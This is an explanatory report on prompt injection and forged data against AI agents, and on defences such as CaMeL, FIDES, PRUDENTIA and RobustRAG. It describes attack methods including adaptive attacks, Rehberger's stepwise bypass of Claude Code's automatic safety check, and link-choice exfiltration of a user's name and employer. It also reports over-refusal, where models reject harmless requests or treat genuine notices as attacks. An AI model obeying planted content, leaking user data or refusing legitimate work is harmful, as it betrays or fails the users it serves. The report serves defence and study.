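An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

```
P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

Independence here means that the result of one attempt doesn't change the odds of the next. For Claude Opus 4.5, p was 0.047, so ten attempts should have succeeded with probability 1 − 0.953^10, or about 38%. Gray Swan's measurements allow a check:

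| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but badly for a hundred, probably because 4.7% is an average over easy and hard cases. Attacks on the easy cases succeed early, which leaves the later attempts for cases where attacks almost never succeed. An attacker who learns from each failure would instead raise the success rate, since later attempts would be better than earlier ones.

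Attackers can also spread their attempts over many people. If the attempts were independent, Opus 5's 2.0% after 15 attempts corresponds to about one success in 740 attempts. This is reassuring for Maria, who might receive one hostile email in a year. But someone who sends that email to 100,000 users of the same assistant could expect about 135 successes if nobody blocks it first.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

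There is good evidence that p changes when the attack changes, though all these calculations assume it stays the same. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a case from August involving Claude Code's Auto Mode, which replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. Auto Mode has been the default since the middle of that month. An outside company commissioned by Anthropic tested it against prompt injection, running 72 scenarios ten times each, and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher with years of experience in such attacks, then built one for this target and succeeded about 60–80% of the time, on a small sample.

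The two results are compatible. If the 720 runs had been independent, one could be fairly confident from the lack of successes that the true rate was below about 0.4%. They were repeats of 72 scenarios, so the real bound is looser. More importantly, the bound covers only attacks like those in the test, and Rehberger's was a different kind.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences against attacks that could adapt to each one. The defences included Spotlighting, StruQ and a later version of SecAlign. Against most of them, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Human attackers in a competition with prize money also got past the defences.

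Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed used automated optimisation, while developers of defences still tested mainly against handwritten templates. A model trained on such templates may learn to recognise their style, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet seemed to do with poisoned tool descriptions.

In the adaptive tests in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attackers could query the defended system as often as they liked and see how it responded. Real attackers can often buy the same product and practise on their own account, and they need to succeed only once before they turn to a real target. Adaptive tests can therefore be fair even though someone who plants a comment on a website may never learn whether an agent read it.

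The laboratories have largely accepted the criticism and made adaptive attacks part of training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) acknowledges that the company's latest models had saturated the common robustness tests, so high scores no longer revealed much. OpenAI therefore trained a model to attack its other models through self-play, in which a system improves by competing against an opponent that is also improving. The attacking model can search for weaknesses on a scale that people can't, and developers can use each successful attack as a training example before release.

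This is a better answer than another fixed benchmark, but it makes the GPT-6 scores harder to interpret. 鲍 reports that OpenAI used GPT-Red's methods both to train the GPT-6 models and to test them. A model trained against one attacker may resist that attacker better than it resists a person with a new idea. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

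### Commands and false claims

Rehberger's attack also exposed a limit that stronger training on commands wouldn't remove, because the site contained no hostile instruction for an instruction hierarchy to rank. "An attack does not tell the model what to do," says Rehberger, quoted by Heaton. The user asked Claude Code only to summarise a web page. The site put obstacles in the agent's way, and the agent got round each with a step that looked reasonable on its own. It declined to run an unknown program it found, but it still ended up running the attacker's code.

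False data is the simpler case. If Maria asks her assistant to pay the plumber using the bank details in his email, a false account number contains no competing instruction for the model to ignore. *The Instruction Hierarchy* trains models to respond as though the planted text weren't there, which wouldn't help here because an assistant that ignored the account number couldn't make the payment.

Developers could try to extend SecAlign's method to claims. The preferred response y_w would question a false account number, and the rejected response y_l would use it. Building such pairs requires knowing which numbers are false, which is easy when the examples are invented. In real use, an honest change of bank details can look exactly like a fraudulent one. In that case, the limit that Fei and colleagues proved applies to a trained model as much as to any filter that has only the text.

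Training can still teach a model to be wary of particular patterns, such as the false memories in Patlan and colleagues' tests. Forged structure also gets past training against commands, as GPT-5.2's results on AgentDojo showed. The figures for late 2026 therefore mainly measure how often planted content can take control of an agent. Maria's concern is broader, because an agent that scores perfectly could still send her money to the wrong person.

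### What caution costs

A model can also learn to ignore or refuse too much, which researchers call over-refusal. In Wallace and colleagues' first experiments, the trained model sometimes refused harmless requests that resembled attacks, such as questions about its system prompt.

Giving outside content less authority mainly hurts agents on context-dependent tasks, such as following the steps in the plumber's email. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences of various kinds on such tasks, and none combined strong protection with high utility and a quick response. Some looked effective on earlier benchmarks because they stopped outside content from influencing the agent at all, and those benchmarks rarely included tasks that needed it. Others refused early, which kept the attack success rate low but made the agent unusable for complex work.

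System cards offer some evidence about current models, but their refusal tests mostly cover requests from users, not instructions in documents. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was more robust to prompt injection than Sonnet 4.6 and also refused more legitimate requests in cybersecurity tests. Those tests concern users who might misuse the model for hacking, so the refusals may be unrelated to the gain in robustness. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but this doesn't show whether it handled legitimate instructions in documents correctly.

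鲍 reports that in its GPT-6 results, OpenAI found that its models sometimes mistook ordinary obstacles in a test for prompt injections. OpenAI said this made the test harder to interpret, because the models had become better at recognising when they were being tested. If Maria's assistant made the same mistake in her inbox, it would take a genuine notice from the mail service for a trick and leave the plumber without an answer.

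False alarms can easily outnumber attacks, because attacks are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about eight web pages in every million. A model that caught all eight but wrongly flagged one ordinary page in a thousand would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every eight correct ones. Hostile content is probably more common in the places attackers choose, such as public forms and the inboxes of finance departments, so a smaller share of the alarms there would be false.

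## Can surrounding software limit the damage?

Even if a model sometimes follows planted commands or relies on false claims, the software around it can prevent some of the resulting harm. Microsoft's rule of thumb for developers is that anything an agent can do for its user, it can also do by mistake or because an attacker told it to. Developers can remove abilities from the agent, or keep them but block actions that depend on text from outsiders.

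Security engineers call the first approach least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions its job requires. An assistant that only summarises Maria's email doesn't need access to her bank account. But people want agents that can do several things, and some abilities are much more dangerous when combined.

### Private data, outside text and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send data out. The untrusted content carries the attacker's command, and the outward connection delivers the stolen data. If any of the three is missing, the theft fails, even if the model is completely deceived. The Supabase agent that copied access keys into a support ticket had all three, as does an email assistant that can read Maria's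 inbox and send replies.

The outward connection is usually the easiest to remove without making the agent useless. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. OpenAI's head of security said it was meant for people at unusual risk because it removes some functionality. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

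It is hard to find every route by which an agent can leak data. Claude's tool for opening web pages could only visit addresses that came from the user, a search, or a page it had already opened. Ayush Paul showed that a hostile site could exploit links on opened pages by offering many of them, so that the agent's choice of links spelled out private details. Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on the pages it had opened. In another case, the agent Claude Cowork could contact only a short list of sites, but the list included Anthropic's own service, where an attacker could receive the stolen files in their own account.

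Preventing theft also leaves other harms. An agent that reads public reviews and places orders could buy the wrong boiler without seeing anything private. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore adds the ability to change things. It advises that, within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
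- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called this the best practical advice available, but soon added that Meta's diagram wrongly marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change things as safe, because this pair can do harm by itself.

### A planner that never reads the email

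Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the agent's work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, moves data between them. If Maria asks for a summary of her latest email, the work proceeds like this:

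1. The privileged model requests the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1`, and gives the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
3. The controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to Maria.

A command hidden in the email reaches only a model that can't act on it. Willison called the design "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and unpleasant to use. A single programming mistake that passes outside text to the privileged model would undo the protection.

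Researchers at Google DeepMind found a deeper flaw two years later. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model makes the right plan, but the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, so the document goes to the attacker even though every step of the plan runs as intended.

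### CaMeL, step by step

The DeepMind researchers built CaMeL to fix this flaw. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) uses a short program to explain how it works. A similar program could handle Maria's request that her assistant pay the plumber 180 euros, using the account number in his email.

```python
email = find_email("plumber's bill")
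account = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the account number", email, AccountNumber
)
pay(account, amount=180)
```

The privileged model writes this program from Maria's request alone, before anything reads the email. A purpose-built interpreter then runs it line by line. When the quarantined model returns an account number, the interpreter records that the number came from an email, whose sender may not be trustworthy. Before running `pay`, the interpreter checks a policy, which might allow payments only to trusted accounts. This account isn't trusted, so the interpreter stops and prompts Maria.

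*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes this as separating control flow, the choice and order of steps, from data flow, the values that pass between them. The original two-model design protected only the control flow. CaMeL also helps with privacy, because the planner doesn't need access to Maria's mail. A large model in the cloud can write the plan while a smaller one on her computer reads the messages.

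CaMeL can also stop some things that a sandbox can't. A sandbox limits what a program can reach. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email at all, a deceived agent can still send confidential data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL checks where each piece of data came from. But CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python, some features of which make it difficult to prove in advance how information will flow.

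The larger limitation is that the planner has to choose the steps without seeing any results. It can't plan for a request such as "do whatever the plumber's email asks", because the steps depend on the email.

### The rule, applied to a payment

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, gives the agent more flexibility. It is an example of information-flow control, which means labelling data by origin, carrying the labels along as the agent works, and blocking actions that depend on data with the wrong label. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two basic labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. When the agent combines data, it also combines the labels, using an operation written ⊔:

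```
T ⊔ T = T        T ⊔ U = U        U ⊔ U = U
```

Anything made partly from untrusted data is therefore untrusted. For a consequential action, such as a payment, the rule in slightly simplified notation is

```
allow f(a₁, …, aₙ)  only if  ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T
```

Here f is the tool, a₁ to aₙ are its arguments, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are their labels. The decision to call the tool has its own label, ℓ_f, which depends on what the planner had read when it made the decision. Maria's payment could go three ways:

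| What happened | Decision to pay | Account number | Amount | Combined label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner read the email itself | U | U | U | U | Blocked |
| The email stayed in a variable, and a second model extracted the number | T | U | T | U | Blocked |
| Maria typed the account number | T | T | T | T | Allowed |

If the planner reads the email, everything it produces afterwards is untrusted, including the amount that Maria gave. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text in variables by default. The planner can open a variable, but doing so restricts its later actions.

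The rule depends only on the labels, so an attacker gains nothing by writing more persuasively. But it would block the plumber's real account number as well as a fraudster's, inconveniencing Maria somewhat whenever the email is genuine.

Developers can relax the rule for arguments that matter less. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write it with a separate limit π for each part of the call:

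```
ℓ_f ⊑ π_f   and   ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ  for every argument i
```

The symbol ⊑ means "at most as restricted as", and T ⊑ U holds. A bank could require a trusted account number but allow the plumber's own words in the payment's reference line.

A second kind of label lists who may read a piece of data. Suppose Maria and her accountant may read an invoice, and Maria and her sister may read a letter. Only Maria may read a text that draws on both, because she is the only person on both lists. FIDES can refuse to send data to anyone who isn't on the data's list, so a command to forward her invoices to a stranger would fail even if it fooled the planner. This protection covers data that the agent sends directly, but an observer might still learn something from which tools the agent calls, or in what order.

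With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark when Costa and colleagues tested it on GPT-4o and o1, both from 2024. With the policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent on GPT-4o and 16% more on o1, because hiding outside text in variables left it free to do more. The variables weren't enough by themselves, since attacks worked against every design, including FIDES, when the researchers turned off the policy checks.

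### Yes-or-no answers and short lists

Structure can also protect an agent when the software chooses it before any hostile text arrives. FIDES can force the quarantined model to answer in a set form, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. Costa and colleagues rank these forms by how much information they can carry:

```
yes/no  ⊑  one item from a list  ⊑  free text
```

A yes or no carries at most one bit of information. A choice between five weekdays carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and free text has no limit. A policy could therefore let a yes or no from an untrusted email influence a consequential action, since one bit is too little to contain a command. For example, Maria might want to accept the plumber's visit only if he offers Thursday, in which case the planner needs only a yes or no from his email.

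The answer can still be false, and how much that matters depends on the question. A false yes about Thursday wastes a morning. "Is this bill genuine?" also has a one-bit answer, but a false yes could cost Maria the whole payment.

Checking a value's type helps even less when the value the attacker wants also fits the type, as a fraudster's account number does. Limiting the quarantined model to a list of accounts Maria had already paid would protect her better. A false email could then, at worst, send her money to someone she had paid before.

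### How the defences handled forged data

Choi and colleagues compared several of these defences on GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, in the AgentDojo tests where 49.1% of forgeries had fooled the undefended agent. Injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time with any defence, but they had succeeded only 0.2% of the time without one. The comparison therefore can't show which defences help against commands, but it clearly separates them on forged data:

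| Defence | How it works | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Checks whether proposed actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans first, then has separate agents carry out the steps | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Makes genuine fields hard to imitate | 28.7% |
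| CaMeL without policies | Separates the planner from the model that reads outside text | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal mode | Also tracks where data came from and enforces policies | 23.1% |
| Progent | Limits which tools and arguments the agent can use | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | Also tracks the indirect influence of untrusted data | 0% |

The input filter detected none of the 108 forgeries. It caught only 326 of the 935 injected instructions, about 35%, even though those came from a public benchmark. Willison argues that even a filter that catches 95% of attacks isn't good enough for security work, because attackers will look for the other 5%.

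The output filter did little better, because the agent's actions fit the user's request. It approved 94 of the 108 forgeries and referred the other 14 to a person, but gave the right reason for only one of those referrals. The other 13 explanations would have misdirected the reviewer.

Without policies, CaMeL has the same weakness that the DeepMind researchers found in the two-model design. The forgeries made the quarantined model extract the wrong value, and the planner then used it. Normal mode should have caught many of these cases, but a bug removed the untrusted label when the quarantined model extracted a value, which made the policies almost useless. A design's guarantee holds only if the program implements the design correctly. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers.

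Progent stopped attacks when its policy restricted the argument that the attacker had changed. Such a policy could protect Maria if she had named the plumber's account. If she had left the agent to find the account, the policy might have no correct value to enforce.

CaMeL's strict mode was the only defence that stopped every forgery, but it also reduced task completion by far the most. The undefended agent completed 86.5% of ordinary tasks (83 of 96), compared with 81.4% with Progent and 36.5% (35 of 96) with strict mode. Some of strict mode's drop may come from the test's policies, which Choi and colleagues had extended to cover unsafe data in the agent's final answer as well as its actions. Normal mode without the bug might offer a better compromise, but the comparison doesn't include a repaired version.

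Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper from researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. An attacker could make an unrestricted agent do anything its user could, so developers have to limit what it can do.

### Designs that lower the cost

Kolluri and colleagues argue that researchers have unfairly measured how much information-flow control hinders agents. Tests usually count a task as failed if the policy blocks any step, and compare the result with an undefended agent that can take any action. Many real agents request the user's approval before doing anything consequential. Compared with those agents, information-flow control saves the user work, because the user needs to review only actions that break the policy.

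The researchers, most at Microsoft, built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES to further reduce the number of questions. FIDES's planner doesn't have access to the policies, so it can open a variable unnecessarily and lose permission to act. PRUDENTIA gives its planner the policies and the labels. Before opening a variable, the planner must explain why this is necessary and list its planned next steps.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes the data's label from U to T. If a legitimate email contains ten jobs that each need a consequential action, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But a mistaken endorsement does more damage than a mistaken approval. If Maria endorses the plumber's email because she recognises the list of jobs, she also endorses the account number at the bottom.

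These are the results on AgentDojo with o3-mini, a small model from early 2025. All four agents could ask for approval:

| Agent | Tasks completed without asking | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic agent with labels and policies | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | about 17 |

The gap in approvals was larger with o4-mini, another 2025 model. PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, PRUDENTIA stopped every attack and never needed approval. But WASP's only legitimate tasks were posting a comment or voting for a post, so the agent never had to read outside text to decide what to do.

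No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals an agent would have needed when not under attack, and assumed that users would approve harmless requests and refuse malicious ones.

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed rules with a second model that reviews each proposed tool call. The reviewer receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a brief history of earlier steps, but never the outside text. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the action serves the user's goal, and whether details such as the recipient match what the user asked for. If a call fails a check, the reviewer returns an explanation and the agent tries once more.

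AgentVisor reduced attack success to 0.65% and cost only 1.45% of utility on average. Ying and colleagues worked with agents built on GPT-4o and the newer GLM-4.7, and tested only handwritten injected instructions. Six of the seven styles of attack succeeded less than 4% of the time against the undefended agent when they came through outside data, so the test was mostly easy. (The seventh succeeded 45% of the time.)

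The design also has two weak points. The agent's second attempt runs without another review, and the history includes short summaries of what earlier tools returned. If Maria's request doesn't contain the plumber's account number, the reviewer may have only one of those summaries to check the number against.

### Who writes the policies?

All the policy-based systems need someone to decide what counts as trusted and which actions are consequential. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users would have to write and update policies. Willison is nervous about any system that requires this of ordinary users, and admits that he struggles with such settings himself despite two decades of work on application security. Choi and colleagues see the same problem for developers, because agents have so many tools and kinds of data. They know of no practical way to generate detailed policies automatically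 with high accuracy.

A model can write a policy from the user's request, as in Progent, but the policy is then only as reliable as the text the model reads. Fei and colleagues showed what happens when that text is a summary containing an attacker's account number.

Companies can assign specialists to limit the damage. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams that a valid login doesn't settle which actions an agent may take, and that they have to keep the agent within permitted bounds. Maria has no security team, so her protection depends on the defaults her assistant's developer chose.

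Those defaults matter now that FIDES is available to developers as a product feature. In *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026), Microsoft announced that its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, included FIDES as an experimental option. Developers label each source of data and specify what each tool may accept. In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts public bug reports, one of which contains a command to post a secret file in a public comment. The agent can be fooled into reading the file, but doing so labels its context private, so the software blocks the comment.

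If a developer forgets to label a source, however, the framework treats it as trusted and public. With an unlabelled mail tool, it would treat every stranger's email as trusted data. Microsoft asked for feedback on whether to reverse this default, which would be safer but would block more legitimate work. It also warns that labels can become too restrictive. Once an untrusted report enters the context, everything the agent does afterwards counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the report.

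The May release shows that information-flow control can work outside a research prototype. It doesn't show that the method is widely used, since the feature is an experimental option and the post includes no user count or results from a deployed agent.

### What approval prompts achieve

When a policy blocks an action, the software usually asks a person to approve it. Willison predicted in 2023 that this would fail because users would learn to click "OK" as quickly as possible. Anthropic's figures from August 2026, which Willison reports, support the prediction. In a test with 1,053 paid developers, one permission request in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it.

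Anthropic calculated that Auto Mode, its automatic check for Claude Code, would have blocked 89% of these commands. The company was testing its own product, and paid participants may have been less careful than people working on their own computers. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that automatic checks can outperform tired people at spotting an obviously dangerous command. But Rehberger's attack got past Auto Mode by using steps that each looked reasonable.

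The result also weakens the assumption in PRUDENTIA's tests that users will refuse malicious requests. But it is another reason to ask users less often, since they are more likely to read one request a day than one every few minutes.

Prompts would also work better if they contained information that didn't come from the deceived model, unlike Claude Code's explanation of the forged comment. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing users the labels and the origin of the data, which the software records and an attacker can't alter. Maria's assistant could tell her that the account number came from an email she received this morning and that she had never paid this account. She might then phone the plumber, which she would have no reason to do if the prompt were only "Pay the plumber 180 euros?"

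### Biased judgement and untrustworthy tools

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four conditions for a secure agent and compares existing defences with them. The agent must act only on the user's instructions, data must flow only where it is allowed to go, the agent's judgement must withstand manipulation, and its tools must do only what they are described as doing. According to the paper, CaMeL fully meets the conditions on instructions and data flow but does nothing to meet those on judgement and tools.

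They express the condition on judgement as

```
J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)
```

J is the agent's decision, q is the user's request and d is the outside data. The attacker adds δ, which doesn't change the correct answer. For example, a scientific paper might include a sentence saying leading experts consider it the best in its field. An agent reviewing the paper should give it the same score with or without that sentence.

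CaMeL and FIDES can't ensure this, because a biased review doesn't require any forbidden action. If Maria asks for the best-reviewed plumber in town and half the reviews are fake, her assistant can follow every rule and still recommend a bad plumber. The equation defines what the agent should achieve, but not how software could enforce it.

Both systems also assume that tools are trustworthy. Costa and colleagues treat tool descriptions as trusted, so FIDES is not designed to stop the poisoned description in the WhatsApp demonstration. This is a serious gap for agents such as OpenClaw, whose users install add-ons from strangers. Qu and colleagues cite a campaign that planted more than 1,000 malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's public directory, and an audit of 42,447 add-ons that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of them.

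False data from a trusted source would also pass the checks. The financial adviser got the altered risk scores from its ordinary market-data tool, which a developer would probably have labelled as trusted. If the plumber's account number is wrong in Maria's own address book, FIDES could label it T and allow the payment.

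## Can an agent check whether what it reads is true?

Defences that block actions don't help when the harm comes from the answer. Suppose Maria asks how long the guarantee on her boiler lasts, and her assistant repeats a wrong figure from a forum post. The defence has no payment or email to block, but she may pay for a repair that the manufacturer would have done for free. The agents that vouched for the invented sanitiser only queried a code graph and answered a question. Blocking also doesn't help when the user asked the agent to make the decision, as with the plumber recommended because of fake reviews.

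An agent can't tell from an origin label alone whether a claim is true, because a manufacturer's page may be out of date and a stranger's forum post may be right. To check the claim, the agent needs other evidence, such as a second source or its own calculation.

### Do agents check before they act?

In *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence*, Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026) tested agents on 55 cases from 11 kinds of technical work, such as restoring a backup. In each case, the agent came across a plausible false claim and had a way to discover the truth. In one, the agent had to choose a web address for exporting a report. The job request and the current registry gave the same address, but an old note said that this address had failed and an earlier one worked. The agent failed the test if it followed the note.

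The researchers ran six models from early 2026 in five agent programs, using 14 combinations of model and program. The agents acted on the false claim in 3,206 of 3,850 runs, or 83.3%. The average for each combination ranged from 55.3%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, to 96.4%, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw. Results also varied greatly between tasks, as these failure rates show:

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | Qwen3.6-Plus in Codex | Qwen3.6-Plus in OpenClaw |
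|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to go ahead with a database migration | 0% | 92% | 92% |
| Decide whether to replace a secret key | 4% | 76% | 80% |
| Choose a fix for a failed software build | 92% | 16% | 84% |
| Choose a component for signing in to a service | 100% | 8% | 100% |
| Average of all 11 tasks | 55.3% | 67.3% | 89.5% |

Neither model consistently checked what it read. In a migration case that the researchers examined closely, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a downloaded helper program, saw that running it would overwrite the decision, and consulted the current records first. It never made a comparable check when choosing a sign-in component. The program around the model also mattered. Qwen3.6-Plus almost always chose the right component in Codex but never in OpenClaw.

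Sheng and colleagues also inspected the code of the four open-source programs. All four could restrict or hold back risky commands, but none could force the agent to verify a claim before relying on it. At most, they included advice to do so.

These failure rates come from a stress test, as the researchers warn, and don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. Every case contained a trap, and the researchers used results from earlier runs to help design later cases. The benchmark does show that agents often fail to check even when they easily could.

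### Telling an agent to be suspicious

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tried several ways to make agents doubt the invented sanitiser. They began with system prompts telling the model to verify every tool result independently and treat outside data as possibly compromised. These prompts had no measurable effect. The models mentioned the instructions in their reasoning but still accepted the false claim.

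The researchers next sent a follow-up message after the model's first answer. A general version asked the model to review its evidence and consider whether any of the data might be unreliable. A specific version asked whether an attacker could have inserted the sanitiser. The table shows how often each model then doubted the data, with 30 trials per condition:

| Follow-up message | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
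|---|---|---|---|
| General, poisoned data | 100% | 96.7% | 73.3% |
| General, clean data | 100% | 96.7% | 73.3% |
| Specific, poisoned data pasted as text | 100% | 43.3% | 26.7% |
| Specific, poisoned data from a tool | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |

The general message made the models doubt clean and poisoned data equally often, so their doubts were no evidence that data was poisoned. If Maria's assistant questioned every bill, she would soon ignore its questions.

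The specific message worked much better with tool results, but only someone who already suspects the right record can write it. Someone who suspects the sanitiser could look for it in the code. The result may also be inflated, because the test tool returned the same records whatever the query, and a model asked to reconsider may have noticed that. The detection rates also don't show whether a model would defend a genuine function if someone suggested it was fake.

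### Giving it something to check against

A second source helped without anyone having to identify the forgery. When agents could also search the source code, and the search showed that the sanitiser didn't exist, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never accepted the false claim in ten trials each. GPT-5-mini accepted it in two of eight trials, after two others failed for technical reasons. With the graph alone, all three had accepted it every time. Most often, the agents pointed out the discrepancy and recommended an investigation.

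Ten trials are too few for a precise estimate, since a model that accepted the claim a quarter of the time could still accept it in none of the ten. The second source that changed the agents' answers was also unusually clear and contradicted the claim outright. In another experiment, the agent could consult work records that didn't mention the sanitiser. It kept its conclusion, explaining that "not all code changes are tracked in work items".

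An attacker could try to poison both sources by planting a matching file in the code. That would be much harder, because other developers normally have to approve new code, while the graph accepted changes from anyone with an authenticated session.

If the agent's connection to the graph were read-only, an attacker couldn't use it to plant records, whichever model the agent runs on. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues say this usually takes one change to the connection settings. Read-only access doesn't protect the process that imports data into the graph or the administrators' accounts, and it also stops agents from making legitimate changes.

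They also tested whether a history of changes would help. When agents could compare the graph before and after the attack, they noticed that the sanitiser was new and flagged it. But when the attacker had edited a genuine function so that it appeared to have passed a security review, the three models accepted the edit in 88 of 89 trials, as it looked like an ordinary software update. The researchers suggest checking whether each edit of this kind has a matching change in the code itself, but they haven't tested this.

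### Ten passages, one of them poisoned

An agent that searches a large collection often has several sources for the same fact. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, a method that checks these sources against one another. The model answers the question from each passage separately, and the software then combines the answers. A poisoned passage can corrupt the answer drawn from it but can't influence how the model reads the other passages.

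The simplest version is a vote on a multiple-choice question. Let v₁ be the number of genuine passages that support the leading answer, v₂ the number that support the runner-up, and k′ the number of poisoned passages. The attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up, so the leading answer is certain to win if

```
v₁ − v₂ > k′
```

Suppose Maria asks whether her guarantee lasts two, five or ten years, and the search returns ten passages:

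| Poisoned passages | Genuine votes for 5 / 2 / 10 years | Lead | Worst result for "5 years" | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 / 2 / 1 | 4 | Wins 6 to 3 | Yes |
| 4 | 4 / 1 / 1 | 3 | Loses 4 to 5 | No |
| 1, and eight genuine passages don't say | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 | Ties 1 to 1 | No |

In the second row, the guarantee fails even though most of the passages are genuine. The problem in the last row may be more common, because passages on the right subject often don't answer the question.

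Free text is harder to count, since "five years" and "60 months" are the same answer. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each separate answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It keeps the keywords that reach a threshold μ and asks the model to answer from those alone, without the passages. In slightly simplified form, a keyword's count among the genuine answers determines what an attacker can do with it:

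```
count ≥ μ              the keyword always stays
μ − k′ ≤ count < μ     the attacker decides
count < μ − k′         the keyword never gets in
```

With a threshold of three and one poisoned passage, a word that appears only in the attacker's passage can't become a keyword. To certify an answer, the researchers run the model on every set of keywords an attacker could produce and check that every answer is correct. They can do this only in testing, where they know which passages are genuine and what the right answer is, so Maria's assistant could use the vote but couldn't certify its answers.

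Xiang and colleagues tested a defense called RobustRAG with Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B, small models from 2023. When one passage in ten was poisoned, they could guarantee correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions but only 26–38% of short-answer questions. When five in ten were poisoned, they could not guarantee any correct answers. RobustRAG did much better than guaranteed against the attacks they tried, which succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with 37–100% without it.

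The method also works less well when the answer depends on more than one passage. If Maria asks whether her boiler is still under guarantee, one document may give the length of the guarantee and another the date of purchase, and neither is enough alone. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones, but leave this for later work.

### Newer ways to find the majority

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), by a team that overlaps with RobustRAG's, also starts by getting a separate answer from each document. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the software keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't conflict. If two sets are equally large, it picks the one whose documents the search engine ranked higher. The first model then reads the chosen documents together, which preserves detail that a list of keywords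 would lose. When GPT-4o-mini wrote short biographies under attack, ReliabilityRAG scored 78–79 out of 100 and RobustRAG scored 60–61.

The preference for high-ranking documents is based on the assumption that the top places are the hardest for attackers to reach. The criminals who pushed their pages up the search results to catch AI agents were trying to overcome that difficulty.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, look for a majority among groups of passages. Their software forms every possible group of three from eight retrieved passages and turns each group into an embedding. It then picks a group from the middle of the tightest cluster that contains more than half of them. Their proof limits how far poisoned passages can shift the meaning of the combined text, which isn't the same as guaranteeing a correct answer. It also requires most of the groups to be free of poison:

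```
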